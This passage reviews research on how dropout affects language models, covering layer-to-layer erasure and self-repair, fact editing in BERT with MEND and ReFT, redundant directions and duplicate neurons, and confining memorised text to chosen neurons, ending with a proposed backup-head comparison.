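Patrawala and colleagues provide some independent evidence, because they studied intact models before removing anything. They compared the directions of different layers' contributions to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, and the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was typically between −0.3 and −0.15. Contributions from layers further apart were unrelated or reinforced each other.

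Training produced this pattern in OLMo 7B, where it was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear by 21%, and then strengthened. The researchers suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes the ones that don't fit.

They then varied how strongly one layer's output was present in the next layer's input. The next layer's opposition changed almost linearly with that strength, increasing when they doubled the output and decreasing when they weakened it. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer often added something in the same direction, partly replacing what was lost. This resembles self-repair, although Patrawala and colleagues caution that it could have a separate cause.

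Only the GPT-2 and Phi families lacked this pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the dropout blocks in these models may be the reason. If so, dropout prevented one kind of compensation instead of causing it.

The dropout penalty may explain this. Suppose one layer adds 1 to a feature and the next subtracts 0.7. If the second layer doesn't adjust to the noise in the first, the penalty is λ(1² + 0.7²) = 1.49λ. If a single layer added the remaining 0.3 directly, the penalty would be only 0.09λ. Dropout could therefore discourage later layers from erasing most of what earlier layers write, while still encouraging several heads to share a role.

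GPT-2's strong copy suppression shows that a model very probably trained with dropout can still contain plenty of erasure. The seven families also differ in data, size and design. Phi's design includes dropout blocks, but these do nothing if the dropout rate is zero, so they don't show that Phi was trained with dropout.

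## Language models trained with and without dropout and then compared

Researchers can train a language model twice with the same data, size and design, changing only the dropout rate. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) did this in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, mainly to learn whether dropout makes language models better or worse. They also tested how easily they could change facts stored in the models, and suggested that dropout leads to "multiple independent copies of facts".

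### Dropout made the models worse

Liu and colleagues trained BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words, on 10 billion tokens of web text. They also trained Pythia models, which learn to predict the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents. They say in the main text that they used BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, but describe BERT-Large in an appendix.

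The language models were trained with dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 in the attention and feed-forward blocks. Some models had "early dropout", which stopped after the first 35% of training.

| Test | Model | Result without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | Both | Lower |
| Preferring a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one (BLiMP) | Pythia | Better |
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) | BERT | Better |
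| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | BERT | Slightly better |

Early dropout also did worse than no dropout, and higher rates did more harm. For the last two tests, the researchers fine-tuned BERT on each task with dropout in every case, so the differences come from pretraining.

### One pass over the data, or many

Dropout reduces overfitting, but a model that trains on each text only once has little opportunity to overfit. Every batch is new, so memorising a passage doesn't reduce the loss later in training. Dropout still has the drawbacks of adding noise and disabling part of the network at each step. Mori and Mignacco's student network also trained on each example once, and with a well-chosen learning rate, the best dropout rate at the start of training was zero.

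Liu and colleagues list BERT, GPT-2 and T5 as trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, note that the LLaMA reports don't mention dropout, and describe leaving it out as the recent trend in large-scale pretraining. A report that doesn't mention dropout is weak evidence that the model was trained without it, but the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied and the open Pythia models definitely had none. Layer dropout is a partial exception to the trend, since Elhoushi and colleagues found that it can make a model usable with layers missing, though the full model performs slightly worse.

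Training on the same text several times has become common as high-quality new text runs short, according to *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025). This repetition brings overfitting back. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes how repeated text loses nearly all its value after a few passes and the model's loss on new text eventually rises. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found that overfitting begins earlier in larger models and later when there is more unique data. It studied models that learn by restoring partly hidden text, and these models resist overfitting better than ordinary language models.

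In these conditions, these recent studies change the training text instead of applying unit dropout to the network. Entropy-guided token dropout drops tokens, and the 2026 augmentation study alters the text in ways borrowed from diffusion models. A third method, BPE-dropout, randomly varies how the same text is split into tokens.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) tested BPE-dropout in 60 models of 45 million parameters, trained for one to 16 passes over the data. Switching it off for the last fifth of training helped very slightly on average. With 16 passes, switching it off halfway through raised the loss by 0.093 bits per byte compared with leaving it on. Variation in the input therefore seems to matter when a model repeats its data many times. But BPE-dropout leaves every unit on, so it doesn't directly reward a network for having spare units.

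### Changing a fact in BERT

If a network stores a fact in one place, a small change there should be enough to replace it, but an edit might miss some copies if there are several. Liu and colleagues used this idea to look for an effect of dropout on how BERT stores facts.

The experiment used facts from ParaRel, a dataset that expresses each relation in several ways, and shuffled the answers within each relation. For example, the edited model might have to say that the capital of France is Rome, however the question is worded. Half of the test facts were shuffled and half were unrelated, so a good edit had to change the right facts without damaging others.

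The experiments used two editing methods, MEND and ReFT. MEND is gradient-based and trains a small extra network to convert the gradient for a new fact into a change to the model's weights. ReFT is representation-based and learns to adjust the model's activations along a few directions, leaving the weights unchanged.

| Method | What it changes | Effect of training without dropout |
|---|---|---|
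| MEND | Weights | Slightly more successful edits, after enough training |
| ReFT | Activations | No significant difference |

The MEND result was statistically significant across five random seeds (p < 0.0001), but all the success rates lay between about 99.2% and 99.7%, so the gap was at most about half a percentage point. The relative difference in failure rates could be large, since 0.8% is more than twice 0.3%, but the models with dropout were still very easy to edit.

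Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to co-adaptation. They argue that dropout discourages features from depending on each other, so the model stores knowledge less locally and ends up with several independent copies of each fact. They suggest that ReFT showed no difference because it works in separate directions of the activations, where the distance between copies matters less. This is possible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result, and an absence of extra copies would also explain that result.

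### Are copies harder to edit?

Copies that are all active at once do not necessarily make gradient-based editing harder, because the gradient reaches every copy. Suppose a neuron has activation a and outgoing weight w, and so contributes wa to an answer's logit. A gradient step of size η that raises the logit changes the weight by ηa and therefore the contribution by ηa². The table compares one neuron with four copies, for η = 0.1.

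| Arrangement | Total contribution | Change after one step |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron with activation 2 and weight 3 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Four copies, each with activation 1 and weight 1.5 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Four copies, each with activation 2 and weight 0.75 | 6 | 1.6 |

The copies are as easy to change as the single neuron, or easier. MEND transforms the gradient before using it, so this calculation is only a guide. Copies would make editing harder if they were in layers that the editor doesn't change, because the edited layers would then have to counteract their effects.

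A backup neuron would be harder to edit than a duplicate because it is inactive until another neuron fails. While its activation is zero, the gradient leaves its outgoing weight unchanged. An edit that suppresses the old fact could then activate the backup and restore the old answer. A model might also use different neurons for different wordings of a question, so an edit made with one wording could miss the others. This is close to Liu and colleagues' original hypothesis that dropout would make the storage of facts less consistent. However, neurons that respond to different wordings don't have duplicate roles, because none of them performs another's function.

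There are also explanations that don't involve copies. A fact spread over many neurons might require a larger edit even if the model stores it only once. Dropout may also make each unit respond to more features, as Marshall and Kirchner argued, so changing one fact would be more likely to disturb others. That would lower the overall success rate, since the test included unrelated facts. The models with dropout were also less capable, which could have made their gradients less useful to MEND.

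The editing result is therefore weak evidence for multiple copies. Liu and colleagues avoided methods that try to locate a fact directly, citing evidence that such methods depend heavily on the input and don't cleanly isolate stored knowledge. But inferring storage from editing has a similar weakness. A more informative test would be to remove neurons until the model lost a fact, and compare the number removed with and without dropout. Researchers would still have to check whether each removed neuron could have supplied the fact alone.

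### Redundant directions and duplicate neurons

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) compared the unembedding matrices of two Pythia-160M models that were identical except that one was trained with dropout on the residual stream. An unembedding matrix converts the final residual stream into logits, and its singular values measure how strongly it responds to different directions in the stream.

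These values were generally lower in the model with dropout, and the difference was largest for about the ten smallest. That model therefore had a clearer set of directions that hardly affect the logits. The study interprets this as a sign of redundancy. For example, if two numbers in the residual stream carry the same signal, the matrix can add them to average out some of the dropout noise. Raising one number and lowering the other by the same amount then has no effect on the output.

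Redundant coding would produce such directions, but a model could also have them because it leaves them unused or uses them for something else. For example, some neurons write mainly to these directions, which lengthens the residual stream, so layer normalisation shrinks all the logits and the model becomes less confident. The study suggests that dropout encourages such neurons, but it didn't count them in the matched pair. They also occur in LLaMA 2, which was probably trained without dropout.

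*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes an older comparison in which Li and colleagues found specialised units for word frequency in word vectors trained without dropout. With dropout, the same information was encoded more redundantly. This is close to what the dropout hypothesis predicts, though word vectors are much simpler than a transformer and have no later layers in which a backup could respond.

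*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 on the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, had "almost no effect" on redundancy. The study measured redundancy by how well random subsets of a layer's neurons performed on new tasks compared with the whole layer. The hypothesis was that dropout would increase redundancy, since each subset would have to be useful by itself. But small subsets already worked well without dropout, which may have left little to gain.

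Where dropout is applied could also explain why an effect is absent. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found many neurons in GPT-2-style models that seemed to do the same thing, including 105 that responded to the start of a text. It considered dropout as a possible cause, but noted that dropout in these models acts on the output of the feed-forward block, after the neurons' contributions are summed.

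This difference matters a great deal for the dropout penalty. Let aᵢ be the activation of neuron i and uᵢⱼ its weight on number j of the block's output. The two kinds of dropout then give these penalties:

$$\text{on neurons: }\lambda\sum_i\sum_j(a_iu_{ij})^2,\qquad \text{on the output: }\lambda\sum_j\Big(\sum_i a_iu_{ij}\Big)^2$$

If one neuron contributes 2 to a single output number, the penalty is 4λ whether dropout is applied to the neurons or to the block's output. If two identical neurons contribute 1 each, dropout on the neurons gives a penalty of 2λ, while dropout on the output still gives 4λ. Dropout on the output therefore doesn't reward duplicate neurons within a block, but it does reward copies in different layers, because each layer's output has its own mask. If Liu and colleagues placed dropout on the block outputs, as the standard version of BERT does, any extra copies of facts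 should be in different layers.

The GPT-2 study offered several other explanations for the duplicates, including weight decay and the benefit of averaging imperfect detectors. Very few of the neurons had nearly identical weights, so many may share a common feature but differ on rarer ones. Neurons with similar weights were more common in GPT-2 small than in GPT-2 medium, even though both were trained with dropout. Comparing GPT-2 small only with Pythia-160M, which was trained without it, would have wrongly made the difference look like an effect of dropout.

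Counts of sparse features could provide another test, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* made its dropout comparison in small parity networks. It also measured features in the language model Pythia-70M, but did not compare them with those in a matching version trained with dropout.

### Confining memorised text to chosen neurons

Ordinary dropout draws a new mask each time an example appears. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) instead gave each training example a fixed mask. Some neurons were on for every example, and each example also had its own small set of memorisation neurons. After training, the researchers switched off all the memorisation neurons.

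The test used CIFAR-10 photographs, 10% of which had random wrong labels that the network could learn only by memorising. The table shows how often networks gave the training label.

| Training method | Correctly labelled images | Mislabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout, all neurons on | 100% | 99.5% |
| Fixed masks, memorisation neurons off | 90.8% | 3.1% |

Ordinary dropout didn't prevent memorisation. Fixed masks largely confined memorisation to neurons the researchers could remove. Nobody removed neurons from the network trained with ordinary dropout, so we can't tell from this comparison where that network stored the wrong labels.

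Other experiments in the study suggest that networks can store memorised labels redundantly across layers even without random masks designed for this purpose. When the researchers reset one layer and retrained it only on correctly labelled images, the network could still reproduce many of the wrong labels, so the other layers must have held the necessary information. Even so, removing about five well-chosen neurons was enough to change the network's answer on a typical mislabelled image, compared with about 16 for a correctly labelled one.

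Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, applied fixed masks to language models. In their smaller experiments, 70% of the feed-forward neurons were always on. Each text also switched on a fixed 30% of the remaining neurons, which they called memorisation sinks. They repeated 100 short stories 128 times during training, alongside 20,000 stories that appeared once.

An ordinary model memorised the repeated stories almost perfectly, with a loss close to zero. Removing the sinks from the researchers' model raised its loss on those stories to about two-thirds of the loss of a model that hadn't memorised them. Its loss on new stories was similar to the ordinary model's. In larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the losses on repeated and new text.

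The comparison also included a method without dropout, in which repeated text could update only the memorisation neurons and other text could update only the rest. Removing the memorisation neurons then damaged the model's performance on new text, because they had been on throughout training and the other neurons had come to depend on them. Dropout's inventors wanted to prevent this kind of co-adaptation. The method with dropout seems to have reduced it by switching the memorisation neurons off for most texts.

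Random masks should encourage redundancy more than fixed masks do. With random masks, any neuron may be off the next time a text appears, so it helps if another neuron holds a copy of the same information. A fixed mask keeps the text's assigned neurons on every time it appears, so a copy elsewhere gives that text no extra protection. Ghosal and colleagues found that their method still worked when 10% of repeats used the wrong mask, but isolated memorised text much less well at 50%. This fits the idea that inconsistent masks spread information across neurons, but it doesn't establish that the neurons held copies. The study also didn't include a language model trained with ordinary dropout.

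### Nobody has counted the backup heads

No published study appears to have counted backup heads in language models that differ only in dropout. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that dropout led to the backup heads in GPT-2 small therefore remains untested, and nobody knows how much dropout adds to the self-repair that occurs without it.

The tools for a direct comparison now exist. Liu and colleagues released their trained models, and the method that Gong and colleagues used to rank backups in GPT-2 small needs no retraining. Gong and colleagues also applied it to eight other models, but not to a pair that differed only in dropout.

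Researchers could start with the Pythia-160M models and the sentences about Mary and John. They would have to find the name movers separately in each model, because different heads may fill that role. They should then remove heads whose total direct effect is similar across the models, since a model that relies more on its name movers has more to repair. Several training runs at each dropout rate would show how much the number of backups varies by chance.

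The count should also distinguish heads that start copying Mary's name from heads that only suppress it less, because dropout could increase the first response and reduce the second while leaving the total amount of self-repair unchanged.
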